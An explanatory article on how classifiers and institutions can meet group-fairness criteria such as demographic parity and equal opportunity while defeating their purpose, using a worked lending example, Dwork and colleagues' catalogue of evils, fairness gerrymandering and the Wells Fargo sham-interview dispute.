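# Degenerate ways of satisfying group-fairness constraints in machine learning

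## What does a group-fairness constraint require, and what does it leave open?

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use machine-learning classifiers to help decide, for example, who gets a loan, who gets an interview, and who is released before trial. A classifier trained only for accuracy can treat demographic groups very differently. Researchers studying educational and employment tests proposed statistical definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s. The debate intensified in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labeled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026, *The Pokémon Theorem*).

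A group-fairness constraint requires some chosen statistic of the decisions, such as the acceptance rate or an error rate, to be equal or nearly equal across groups. Because the constraint applies only to that statistic, a set of decisions can satisfy it and still defeat its purpose. Such a set of decisions is a degenerate solution. For example, a lender can equalize acceptance rates by refusing every applicant, which helps none of the groups.

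### Scores, thresholds and a small example

Most classifiers first give each person a score, which here means an estimated probability that the person is qualified (will repay the loan, finish the degree, do the job well). A decision rule then turns the score into a yes or a no, usually by accepting everyone above some threshold. A score is calibrated if, among people with the same score, the share who are qualified equals that score. For example, 60 percent of the people with a score of 0.6 are qualified. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are qualified.

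Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Its score takes four values and is calibrated in both groups.

| Probability of being qualified | People in A | People in B | Gain from accepting one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 10 | +0.8 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 20 | +0.2 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 30 | −0.4 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 40 | −0.8 |

The base rates are 53 percent in A and 34 percent in B. The lender's gain is the expected number of qualified people it accepts minus the expected number of unqualified ones. Accepting someone whose probability of being qualified is p therefore adds p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. With no constraint, the lender accepts everyone at 0.9 and 0.6 and nobody else. It accepts 60 people from A, for a gain of 30, and 30 from B, for a gain of 12, so its total gain is 42.

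The same rule is also the most accurate. An error is either an unqualified applicant accepted or a qualified one refused, and the expected number of errors always equals 87 (the expected number of qualified applicants) minus the gain. So in this example, maximizing gain is the same as maximizing accuracy.

The single cut-off holds beyond this example. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) considered a decision maker who gains 1 from each correct positive decision and loses c on every positive decision, correct or not. They proved that the best unconstrained rule is to say yes whenever p is at least c, with the same c for every group. The lender's case corresponds to c = 0.5.

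One threshold for everybody has a good claim to being fair in itself, and Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, defend it on roughly that ground. But it leaves the two groups with different numbers on every statistic that people commonly compare:

| Expected result of the unconstrained rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate: share of the group accepted | 60% | 30% |
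| True positive rate (recall): share of the qualified accepted | 45 of 53, or 85% | 21 of 34, or 62% |
| False positive rate: share of the unqualified accepted | 15 of 47, or 32% | 9 of 66, or 14% |
| Precision: share of the accepted who are qualified | 45 of 60, or 75% | 21 of 30, or 70% |

These gaps arise without anyone being misjudged. The threshold determines the decision for people at the margin, but all four statistics average over people well away from it, and A has more people far above it. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this infra-marginality, a term from economics. When base rates differ, the distributions of risk must differ too, so a common threshold will typically give unequal error rates however good the score is.

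### The four criteria

Write Y = 1 for a qualified person, D = 1 for an accepted one, and G for the group.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal acceptance rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Whether anyone is qualified does not enter into it. The lender misses by 30 percentage points.

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that a qualified person has the same chance of a yes in either group:

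P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed it as a relaxed version of a stricter criterion of theirs, equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates together:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

Demographic parity allows careless selection within one group, as long as every group is selected at the same rate. It also rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ, whereas a perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds.

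Predictive parity requires equal precision:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Equal precision across groups is easy to confuse with calibration, and Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) carefully distinguish the two in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. The lender's score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet precision differs by five points because half of the people accepted from A have a score of 0.9, compared with only a third of those accepted from B.

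Imposing all of the criteria at once creates conflicts when base rates differ between groups. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) shows that demographic parity and equalized odds can then both hold only if the classifier is random. In its hypothetical example, 6,000 experienced workers and 2,000 young workers apply to a bank for mortgages. A third of the experienced workers repay on time, compared with a tenth of the young workers. In the first set of results, the bank selects 30 percent of the repayers and 30 percent of the non-repayers in each group. This satisfies both criteria exactly, but it identifies repayers no better than selecting applicants at random.

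### What people want from the criteria

Part of the motive for group-fairness constraints is legal. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that US disparate impact law can prohibit an employment or housing practice that has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, even if the effect is unintentional. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a high-school diploma requirement that kept Black employees from promotion and had little relation to job performance. US employment guidelines also contain a "four-fifths rule", under which the selection rate for any group should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The lender's ratio is 50 percent, well below that threshold. Demographic parity is similar to the four-fifths rule but stricter. However, *Common fairness metrics*, in the user guide for the Fairlearn software toolkit, warns that the four-fifths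 rule has no validity outside US employment law and that, even there, failing it does not prove discrimination.

Another motive for using a criterion that ignores the labels is that the labels may be wrong. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, point out that police patrol minority neighborhoods more heavily, so arrest records overstate the difference in actual offending. Sometimes there are no reliable labels at all, which according to Bargh and colleagues is why many legal and professional frameworks rely on demographic parity.

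Fairlearn distinguishes allocation harms, where a system hands out jobs or loans unequally, from quality-of-service harms, where it works worse for some groups, as face recognition has for people with dark skin. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, acknowledge that the field has no agreed principles, but they find a common motive in its early cases and stated aims, to improve the situation of people who are treated worse than their peers without justification.

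A constraint has therefore missed its purpose if the gap closes but the people on the wrong side of it are no better off, or have a new grievance. This test depends on how much one trusts the score. Someone in B with a score of 0.3 may be a bad risk, or may be a good risk whose score is too low because of biased records. In the second case, accepting that person is just what the constraint is for. The lender's example assumes that the scores are right, which is rarely a safe assumption in real cases.

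### From a criterion to an optimization problem

A criterion alone does not pick out a decision rule. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues observe that many rules generally satisfy any given criterion, so that someone still has to choose among them, and they assume a policymaker will take the one with the highest utility. Fairness thereby becomes constrained optimization. For the lender and demographic parity, the problem is:

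maximize the sum of (2p − 1) over everyone accepted, subject to |acceptance rate of A − acceptance rate of B| ≤ ε

Here ε is a small tolerance, such as one or two percentage points. Setting it to zero requires exact equality.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) frames the general problem as minimizing classification error subject to linear inequalities on group averages. A requirement that two averages be equal becomes two inequalities, which limit the difference in each direction. Each inequality includes a little slack to allow for sampling error. The method looks for the most accurate classifier, or random mixture of classifiers, that satisfies these inequalities.

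Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all fit this form, but predictive parity does not. The first three average over fixed sets of people, such as everyone in B or everyone qualified in B. Predictive parity compares precision, which averages over the people accepted, and that set changes with the classifier.

The objective measures the lender's gain, and the constraint limits the difference between two rates. How B's applicants fare matters only so far as it affects one of those quantities. Some people therefore compare this to specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving what its author intended.

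### What equality leaves open

Mittelstadt and colleagues describe most group-fairness criteria as "underspecified". Demographic parity holds at any acceptance rate from 0 to 100 percent, provided the rate is the same in each group. The lender can satisfy it by accepting nobody, for a gain of 0, by accepting all 200 applicants, for a gain of −26, or by tossing a coin for each applicant, for an expected gain of −13. Hardt and colleagues note that constant decisions also trivially satisfy equalized odds. Predictive parity differs because accepting nobody leaves no precision to compare, and accepting everybody makes precision equal to the base rate, which is 53 percent in A and 34 percent in B.

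A solver that maximizes gain will not return any of these, since it can do better than 0. But the objective excludes solutions only according to how much gain they lose, so it will not exclude a degenerate solution that loses little. There are three kinds of such solutions, and they differ in who is made worse off.

In leveling down, a better-off group loses and nobody else gains. Suppose the lender changes nothing for B but refuses the 30 people in A at 0.6. Both acceptance rates are now 30 percent, but 30 people who were worth lending to have lost their loans and nobody in B has gained. Mittelstadt and colleagues reserve the term for losses like these, which nobody else needs in order to gain. It would not cover a lender who had only 90 loans to give and moved 15 of them from A to B, because B would get the loans that A lost. Leveling down is often the easiest way to close a gap.

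Hardt and colleagues point out that a decision maker can also satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages agree. This can happen without malice where there is little training data on the second group. The people accepted from that group then default or fail in larger numbers and the group acquires a bad record, an outcome that *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls a self-fulfilling prophecy. Equal opportunity also permits accepting unqualified people, because it ignores false positives. In a hiring example from Makhlouf and colleagues, an employer satisfies equal opportunity by hiring half of the qualified women and half of the qualified men, even though it also hires 94 unqualified men.

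The remaining kind, cherry-picking, consists of wrong choices within a single group. In *Cherry on the Cake*, Favier and Calders (2024) say a classifier cherry-picks if it may accept one person while rejecting another from the same group who is more likely to be qualified. The lender would be cherry-picking if it filled B's 30 places from the people at 0.1 and rejected everyone at 0.9 and 0.6. B's acceptance rate would still be 30 percent. Baumann and colleagues frame nearly the same condition as a requirement to avoid such choices, and they call a violation a failure of within-group fairness.

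These last two overlap but are not the same. A lender that fills B's places by lottery does both. A lender that accepts the 60 highest-ranked applicants in B takes 30 at 0.3, most of whom will default, but it does not pass over anyone better in B.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness, in the sense that if the two groups' data differ at all, a classifier that satisfies every criterion on the list will violate some other one. Their definition of a criterion includes the average of almost any function of people's features, so many of these violations would trouble nobody. They also show that the worst remaining violation can shrink as well-chosen criteria are added. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to give up on constraints. But it does show that satisfying a list of them doesn't prove a classifier fair, which is a reason to also look at which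 people it accepted.

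## What did the first catalogue say statistical parity can hide?

Dwork, Hardt, Pitassi, Reingold and Zemel had online advertising in mind when they wrote *Fairness Through Awareness* in 2011. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in 2010 that the ad network x+1 sorted website visitors into 66 groups, which the bank Capital One used to choose which credit card to show each visitor. One group, "White Picket Fences", contained people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income a little over $50,000. Such sorting makes it easy to steer minorities toward worse credit offers, which is illegal. The researchers did not want to rely on the company's good faith. Their appendix, the "Catalog of Evils", lists six things that such a company might do to a protected group.

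### The six evils

In blatant explicit discrimination, the company checks whether a person belongs to the group and gives members a worse outcome. It can often get the same result without checking, because other information reveals membership. The catalogue's term for this is redundant encoding. Its example is the "Gaydar" study of Facebook, which used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting his own stated preference from his profile would hide very little.

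Redundant encoding can arise without anyone knowing. Makhlouf and colleagues describe an automated system that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School, using records of earlier decisions by human screeners. The screeners had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which non-native speakers of English made more often. As a result, the system linked birthplace and address to rejection. That link remained after non-native applicants' English had improved, so the system could reject an excellent candidate because of their address.

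Redlining is a well-known form of redundant encoding in which the neighborhood is a proxy for the group. Lenders deny or limit services to a district because its residents are people of color or poor. The catalogue's next item generalizes redlining to cutting off business with any segment of the population in which the group is overrepresented, even if it is a minority there.

Elsewhere in the paper, Dwork and colleagues show how effective this can be with an example. The protected group is 10 percent of the population, and 90 percent of its members have low credit scores. An equal number of other people have low scores. In a population of 1,000, that makes 90 of the group's 100 members and 90 of the 900 others. A hostile company could show people with low scores an insulting advertisement instead of the ordinary loan advertisement. The insult would drive away 90 percent of the group and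 only 10 percent of everyone else, although half of the people who saw it would not be members of the group.

In the self-fulfilling prophecy, a company gives a group a bad record by accepting badly chosen members. The catalogue covers both companies that pick the "wrong" members on purpose and companies that pick at random.

In reverse tokenism, a company rejects one obviously qualified person from outside a group for show, where ordinary tokenism would accept one member of the group. When a member of the group complains of discrimination, the company can point to this better-qualified person, whom it also refused. It could use the same "token rejectee" to answer every such complaint. The lender with 200 applicants could refuse one of the 30 people in A with a score of 0.9, which would reduce its total gain of 42 by 0.8, or about 2 percent. It would still accept people in A with a score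 of 0.6, so this is cherry-picking within A to defend the treatment of B.

### What parity does stop

A common policy against discrimination, which Dwork and colleagues call "fairness through blindness", is to remove race, sex and similar attributes from the data. Redundant encoding defeats this policy because the company can use the remaining data in place of the removed attributes.

Demographic parity does not depend on which data the company used. When every outcome is equally common inside and outside the group, Bayes' rule implies that the outcome carries no information about membership:

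P(member | outcome) = P(outcome | member) × P(member) / P(outcome) = P(member)

The last step holds because parity makes P(outcome | member) equal to P(outcome). If members are 10 percent of the population, they are also 10 percent of the people who see any given advertisement. In this sense, parity neutralizes redundant encoding. The company with the insulting advertisement fails the test because it drives away 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other.

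Statistical parity defends against explicit discrimination, redundant encoding, redlining and cutting off a segment of the population, but it protects only the group's overall acceptance rate. A lender could keep refusing everyone in a redlined district and restore parity by accepting more members of the group who live elsewhere, which would not help the district's residents.

Dwork and colleagues' own remedy is to treat similar people similarly. They acknowledge that this rule alone would not prevent the insulting advertisement, because people with low scores are not similar to people with high scores. For groups that differ this much, they propose still requiring parity and applying their rule within each group.

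### Three examples that survive parity

The paper's main text gives three cases in which statistical parity holds but the outcome is still "blatantly unfair" from an individual's point of view.

The first, reduced utility, involves no ill will. Suppose that the most talented students in the protected group study science and engineering and the less talented study finance, while outside the group the reverse is true. An employer that wants the most talented people doesn't know this and recruits from finance. If each population has 100 graduates, 50 of them talented, and the employer hires everyone who studied finance, it hires 50 people from each population and parity holds exactly. But all 50 hires from outside the group are talented, and none of the 50 from the group are. An employer that took membership into account could have hired engineers from the group and finance graduates from outside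 it, and all 100 would have been talented. Ignoring membership harms both the employer and the talented engineers it passed over.

The second example is the self-fulfilling prophecy again. The paper calls the malicious version "senseless" because the company loses money on the people it picks. Carelessness is a more plausible cause than malice in most settings.

In subset targeting, the advertiser treats different parts of the group differently. Dwork and colleagues imagine one that shows a product to members who are likely to want it and to outsiders who are very unlikely to. Suppose it shows the advertisement to 10 percent of 1,000 members and 10 percent of 9,000 outsiders. If half of the 100 members and 1 percent of the 900 outsiders click, the advertiser would get 50 clicks from members and 9 from outsiders. Members would be 10 percent of the audience but about 85 percent of the people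 who click. The advertiser can therefore compile a list that consists mostly of members, even though it showed the advertisement to both groups at the same rate.

| Practice | Can ignorance alone cause it? | Does parity in the group's overall rate stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit discrimination | No | Yes |
| Redundant encoding | Yes | Yes |
| Redlining | No, as the catalogue defines it | Yes |
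| Cutting off a segment | Yes | Yes |
| Reverse tokenism | No | No |
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Yes | No |
| Reduced utility | Yes | No |
| Subset targeting | Yes | No |

Statistical parity can hide four practices, three of which can happen by accident. An investigator who looks only for bad intentions or only at acceptance rates would miss those three.

### Targeting or excluding part of a group

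Dwork and colleagues return to subsets near the end of the paper, with an example about HIV. An advertiser wants to reach HIV-positive people, but the ad network must maintain parity for them as a protected group. At first this frustrates the advertiser, because HIV-positive people must be no more common in its audience than in the population. But suppose the advertiser cares most about reaching people with AIDS, a subset of those with HIV.

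The paper gives no numbers, so this example assumes a population of 10,000 in which 1,000 people have HIV and 50 of those have AIDS. The network shows the advertisement to the 50 people with AIDS and to 450 of the 9,000 people without HIV. The rate is 5 percent in both groups, as parity requires. Of the 500 viewers, 10 percent are HIV-positive, the same share as in the population. But all 50 of those HIV-positive viewers have AIDS, so 10 percent of the audience has AIDS, compared with 0.5 percent of the population. The advertiser has reached everyone it most wanted to reach. Parity has affected only the 950 people who have HIV without AIDS, none of whom see the advertisement.

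The same trick can be used to exclude people. The network puts those 500 people into one category, and the advertiser refuses to do business with anyone in it. This shuts out every person with AIDS, while the advertiser loses only 5 percent of its potential customers without HIV. Parity still holds because 95 percent of each group remains. The advertiser doesn't need to know who has AIDS, because it acts only on the category.

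Dwork and colleagues say that the protection statistical parity offers is not "hereditary," meaning that hiding membership in a group does not hide membership in its subsets. They conclude that parity is a poor way to keep sensitive information from advertisers.

### Fairness gerrymandering

An obvious response is to require parity for the subsets too. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) works out what that would involve. Its title refers to drawing electoral districts to favor one party. In the paper's example, half of the population is Black and half white, and half of each race is male. A classifier accepts all Black men and all white women, and nobody else.

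| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Black and white together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier satisfies statistical parity when race and sex are checked separately, yet it can never accept a Black woman. If each applicant has an even chance of being qualified, independent of race and sex, the classifier also satisfies equal opportunity on each attribute. Among women, it accepts unqualified white applicants and rejects qualified Black ones.

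The example is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard machine-learning methods to real data. They describe the problem as "intentional or inadvertent". It can be inadvertent because separate constraints on race and sex still let a solver offset a low rate for one combination of the two with a high rate for another. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), experiments published in 2019 found that several common fairness methods often met their constraints on single attributes but left substantial gaps between combinations.

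The definition that Kearns and colleagues propose takes the size of a subgroup into account. For every subgroup g in some chosen collection, it requires:

P(member of g) × |P(D = 1) − P(D = 1 | member of g)| ≤ γ

Here γ is a tolerance. Black women make up a quarter of the population in the example and their acceptance rate is 50 points below the average, so the left-hand side is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125, well above a tolerance of 0.01. Weighting by subgroup size makes sense statistically, because small samples often show large gaps by chance, but it leaves tiny subgroups with little protection. In the targeting example, people with AIDS are 0.5 percent of the population, and they see the advertisement at a rate of 100 percent against an average of 5 percent. That gives 0.005 × 0.95, or 0.00475, which is within the same tolerance.

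Someone also has to choose which subgroups to include. The collection cannot include every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the set of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore restrict it to subgroups defined by simple rules on protected attributes, such as every combination of race, sex and disability. Even then, by their count, d protected attributes produce 2^d groups, or 262,144 for 18 attributes.

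A moderately large data set is enough to estimate all of those rates, but searching through them is hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts noisy labels somewhat better than chance. The two are connected because if a subgroup's acceptance rate is unusual, knowing who belongs to it helps predict who is accepted. Weak agnostic learning is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple combinations of attributes, so nobody should expect a fast method that always finds the violation. In practice, though, ordinary tools such as logistic regression often solve learning problems that are hard in theory, and an auditor can use them to look for violations.

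### Interviews that could not lead to a job

*Fairness Through Awareness* also describes a version of the self-fulfilling prophecy that needs no algorithm. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky reported that some firms had auditors who checked that they interviewed enough minority candidates. The firms apparently took less care to invite the best of these candidates, who might have competed well with the stronger non-minority applicants. The paper cites only a private communication for this and names no firm, so the example is weak evidence on its own.

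A much better documented dispute began in 2022 at Wells Fargo, the fourth-largest US bank. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2024) sets out the history. In 2020 the bank announced that at least half of the candidates interviewed for most US jobs paying more than $100,000 had to be "diverse" in race or ethnicity, sex, sexual orientation, veteran status or disability. This rule set a minimum share of interviews rather than requiring parity, but managers could likewise satisfy it without regard to whom they picked. The bank reported that by the end of 2020, 91 percent of the openings covered by the rule had a diverse slate of candidates.

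In May 2022 the *New York Times* reported that seven current or former employees in the wealth-management unit had been told to interview diverse candidates for jobs that had already gone to someone else. Shareholders sued the following month, alleging that the bank had misled investors about the policy, and they collected further accounts. A vice president in North Carolina said that she had been a candidate in at least six such interviews. A recruiting consultant estimated that sham interviews took place for 70 to 80 percent of openings in commercial banking. For one job in Texas, she had three candidates with the necessary experience, and to comply she added a fourth with no direct banking experience.

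The Texas interview resembles the practice that Zarsky described, since the recruiter filled a place with someone who was unlikely to do well. The catalogue has no entry for the different problem of interviews for jobs that were already filled, where the interview is worthless even if the candidate is excellent. Any rule that counts favorable decisions relies on those decisions doing their recipients some good.

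The bank's diversity chief said that it had looked into the specific allegations and could not corroborate them. Fortune (2022) quoted the bank as saying that nobody should go through an interview "without a real chance of receiving an offer". The bank also said that racial and ethnic minorities made up 42.3 percent of hires at that level of pay in 2021, up from 36.9 percent in 2019. That is some evidence that not every interview was a sham, although comparing two years cannot separate the effect of the rule from everything else that changed. The bank suspended the policy in June 2022. According to Insurance Journal (2022), it reinstated the policy on August 1 after interviewing recruiters and hiring managers about how to avoid the alleged abuses.

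The bank's lawyers argued that it had promised only to interview a pool of candidates that was half diverse, and had said nothing about hiring them. This was an accurate reading of the rule, but Judge Trina Thompson rejected the argument in July 2024. The bank had presented the rule as a way to improve diversity, she reasoned, so a reasonable investor would expect the bank to apply it in a way that could do so. A judge must assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the sham interviews had happened.

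No court decided the question. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without enforcement action, as Dale (2024) reported in *Compliance Week*. The shareholders' suit was months from trial when the two sides settled for $85 million, and the court gave final approval on May 21, 2026, according to *Wells Fargo (SEB)*, a case summary by the shareholders' law firm, Kessler Topaz. The bank did not admit liability. The settlement provides nothing for the people who were interviewed, and Banking Dive reported that about $59 million would remain for shareholders after fees and costs.

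A related suit accused the bank's directors of failing to oversee its lending as well as its hiring. Under the same court's *Order Granting Motion for Final Approval of Proposed Settlement* (2026), the bank will create a $100 million fund to help low- and moderate-income borrowers with mortgages, and the directors' insurers will pay the bank $10 million. Named employees' accounts make it likely that some interviews were shams, but the only estimate of how common they were comes from one unnamed recruiter.

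## How can parity be met by accepting unqualified members of one group?

Hardt and colleagues objected that demographic parity lets a decision maker choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Hardt's blog post *approaching fairness* (2016) gives the example of a luxury hotel chain that shows a promotion to some wealthy white people, who are likely to visit. It shows the same promotion to an equal fraction of Black people, but picks less affluent people who are unlikely to visit.

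The lender with 200 applicants accepts 60 of the 100 people in A when it has no constraint. Suppose it now also accepts 60 of the 100 people in B so that the acceptance rates match. Its results depend heavily on which 60 people it picks from B.

| How the lender picks 60 people from B | Expected number qualified | Gain from B | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 30 (50%) | 0 | 30 |
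| At random | 20.4 (34%) | −19.2 | 10.8 |
| Lowest scores first | 10 (17%) | −40 | −10 |

Parity is exact in every row, so an auditor who sees only acceptance rates cannot tell the rows apart. A gap in precision between the groups would not prove careless selection either. Precision is 75 percent in A, so even the most careful selection from B leaves a gap of 25 points.

A solver that has these scores and maximizes gain would never choose either of the last two rows. If it had accepted someone from B at 0.1 and refused someone from B at 0.9, swapping them would raise the gain by 1.6 and keep B's acceptance rate at 60 percent. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) prove this in general in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. At any given acceptance rate, accepting a group's highest scorers first is best for the institution if its gain rises with the score, and best for the group if the benefit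 of being accepted rises with the score. The most profitable way to satisfy equal opportunity also accepts the highest scorers first, provided that the gain divided by the probability of being qualified also rises with the score, as it does for the lender.

An auditor who has the lender's scores can look for such swaps. *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (Kleine Buening, Segal et al., 2022) defines two suitable tests. A policy is "swap stable" if, whenever it is more likely to choose one person than another, choosing the first instead of the second is at least as good for the decision maker. Picking B's lowest scorers fails this test. Comparing people within B does not reveal a lottery, because everyone in B has the same chance. But a lottery fails the second test, "local stability", which requires that guaranteeing any one person a place does not raise the total gain. Someone in B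 with a score of 0.9 has a 60 percent chance in the lottery, and guaranteeing that person a place would add 0.32 to the total gain. Taking the highest scorers first passes both tests.

### Careless selection without malice

Those tests rely on the decision maker's own estimates, so they detect only bad choices that the decision maker could have recognized as bad. They miss the careless selection that Hardt and colleagues expect when there is little training data on a group.

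Suppose the lender has had so few borrowers from B that it cannot tell B's applicants apart. It gives all 100 of them a score of 0.34, B's base rate, which is calibrated because 34 percent of them are qualified. With no constraint, the lender would refuse them all, since 0.34 is below one half. If it has to accept 60 of them, it can only choose at random, which produces the random row of the table. The most profitable way to satisfy parity with this score would be to accept 30 people from each group, but the lender would still have to choose B's 30 at random. A solver can therefore select at random within a group even when its score is calibrated and it is maximizing gain.

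More data will not help if the features predict poorly for one group. Hardt and colleagues studied 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003 and found that the scores predicted default less accurately for minority groups than for white people. They imagined a lender that profits from a group of borrowers only if at least 82 percent of them do not default. This lender would earn 69.8 percent of the maximum profit under demographic parity and 92.8 percent under equal opportunity. It would take the highest scorers first in every group, so none of the lost profit comes from careless selection.

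A constraint can also give the decision maker a reason to become better informed. Hardt and colleagues argue that, without one, a decision maker may not find it worthwhile to learn to classify a small group, and the group's qualified members suffer as a result. They say equal opportunity and equalized odds shift this burden to the decision maker. Parity does the same in the lender's case. With no constraint, learning to score B properly would raise the gain from B from 0 to 12. If the lender has to accept 60 people from B, the same knowledge is worth 19.2, the difference between the first two rows of the table. Careless selection is therefore likely to last mainly where better data are expensive, or where the person choosing does not bear the losses, as with a recruiter who has to fill a quota of interviews.

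### Effects on the group's record

Liu and colleagues model one round of the process behind the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which decisions change a group's record. In their simulations, credit scores range from 300 to 850. A borrower who repays gains 75 points, one who defaults loses 150, and an applicant the bank refuses keeps the same score. A loan therefore raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds.

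The table below applies these figures to B.

| People accepted from B | Change in B's average credit score | Share of the qualified accepted | Share of the unqualified accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 highest scorers (no constraint) | +2.25 | 62% | 14% |
| 60 highest scorers | −22.5 | 88% | 45% |
| 60 at random | −44.1 | 60% | 60% |
| 60 lowest scorers | −67.5 | 29% | 76% |

Careful selection does about half as much damage as a lottery, but it still does some because half of the 60 people default. If parity requires too high an acceptance rate, a group can end up with a worse record even when the lender picks its best members.

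Whether parity lowers the disadvantaged group's average credit score depends on the lender's costs. Liu and colleagues ran their simulation on the same 2003 credit data, with white and Black borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, it did not, because the bank then lent cautiously to everybody. Equal opportunity did not lower the average in either case, although the paper also shows that neither criterion is better for the group in all settings. Parity is more likely to lower the average when the disadvantaged group is small, because the common approval rate then depends mostly on profits from the larger group. The model assumes that being refused a loan has no effect on a person's score, which may make refusal look better than it is.

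Lending to riskier applicants can also benefit the lender later. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, note that borrowers who repay come back with better scores, which reduces the lender's future losses. They too used the 2003 data, with the same rewards and penalties for borrowers, except that a refusal now lowered an applicant's score by 50 points. On the original data, the lender's best threshold for Black applicants was about 655. After one round of lending had changed the scores, the lender would have done at least as well with a threshold of about 580, while refusing fewer Black applicants. The policy was meant to lower the refusal rate of the worse-off group. When the aim was instead to equalize the two groups' refusal rates, the lender also accepted fewer white applicants, and its losses on them outweighed the benefit.

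In another simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that repaying a loan did nothing for a borrower's score and that defaulting lowered it by 150 points. As the lender accepted more Black applicants, their average chance of repaying fell, but the lender's predictions became more accurate because it correctly refused some earlier defaulters, whose scores were now very low. The assumption is extreme, but the simulation shows how a self-fulfilling prophecy can go unnoticed when a system's owners evaluate it by accuracy.

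### Incentives to become qualified

So far each person's chance of being qualified has changed only as a result of the lender's decisions. People also choose whether to train, save or study, and the selection rule affects whether the effort is worthwhile. If acceptance is worth V to someone, becoming qualified raises their expected reward by:

V × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

This assumes that a newly qualified person would be treated the same as the group's existing qualified members. The difference in brackets comes from the last two columns of the table above. It is 48 percentage points with no constraint and 43 when the lender takes B's 60 highest scorers. Under a lottery it is zero, so the loan gives nobody in B a reason to become qualified. When the lender takes the lowest scorers first, it is −46 points, so becoming qualified reduces a person's chances of getting the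 loan.

Economists studied this effect long before machine learning researchers did. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, model job assignments in which employers' beliefs about a group and the productivity of its workers influence each other. An employer that thinks poorly of minority workers has to lower its standard for them to meet a target. If the standard falls far enough, these workers can expect to get the better job without acquiring the skills for it, so fewer of them acquire those skills, which confirms the employer's belief. Coate and Loury prove that this can happen even when the groups start out equal. Affirmative action can therefore create a real difference in productivity, which employers then correctly perceive.

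In *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) describe the model's two possible results as a "patronising" equilibrium, in which the stereotype persists, and a "benign" one, in which it disappears and both groups are equally represented. The lender's example suggests why either could happen. If the lender had at first accepted only the 10 people in B at 0.9, being qualified would have been worth just 25 points. Also accepting the people at 0.6 would have raised this to 48. Lowering the standard weakens the incentive only beyond that point.

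Some experimental evidence suggests that affirmative action can work. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) induced discrimination in a simple laboratory labor market, then paid firms a subsidy for hiring the workers they had been avoiding. Subsidies of different sizes and durations all nearly eliminated the discrimination. However, a firm can hire workers for the subsidy without thinking any better of them, so this is weaker evidence that firms' beliefs about those workers would improve.

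In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) let the institution adjust V. They first equalize true and false positive rates between groups, then set rewards and penalties so that both groups behave similarly. This makes base rates equal, so equalized odds and predictive parity can hold together, which is normally impossible when base rates differ. But the same decision may have to carry different consequences for different groups. For example, if qualifying costs people in B twice as much, a yes may have to be worth twice as much to them. Adjusting V has no effect in a lottery, where V is multiplied by zero.

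### Biased labels and unjust inequality

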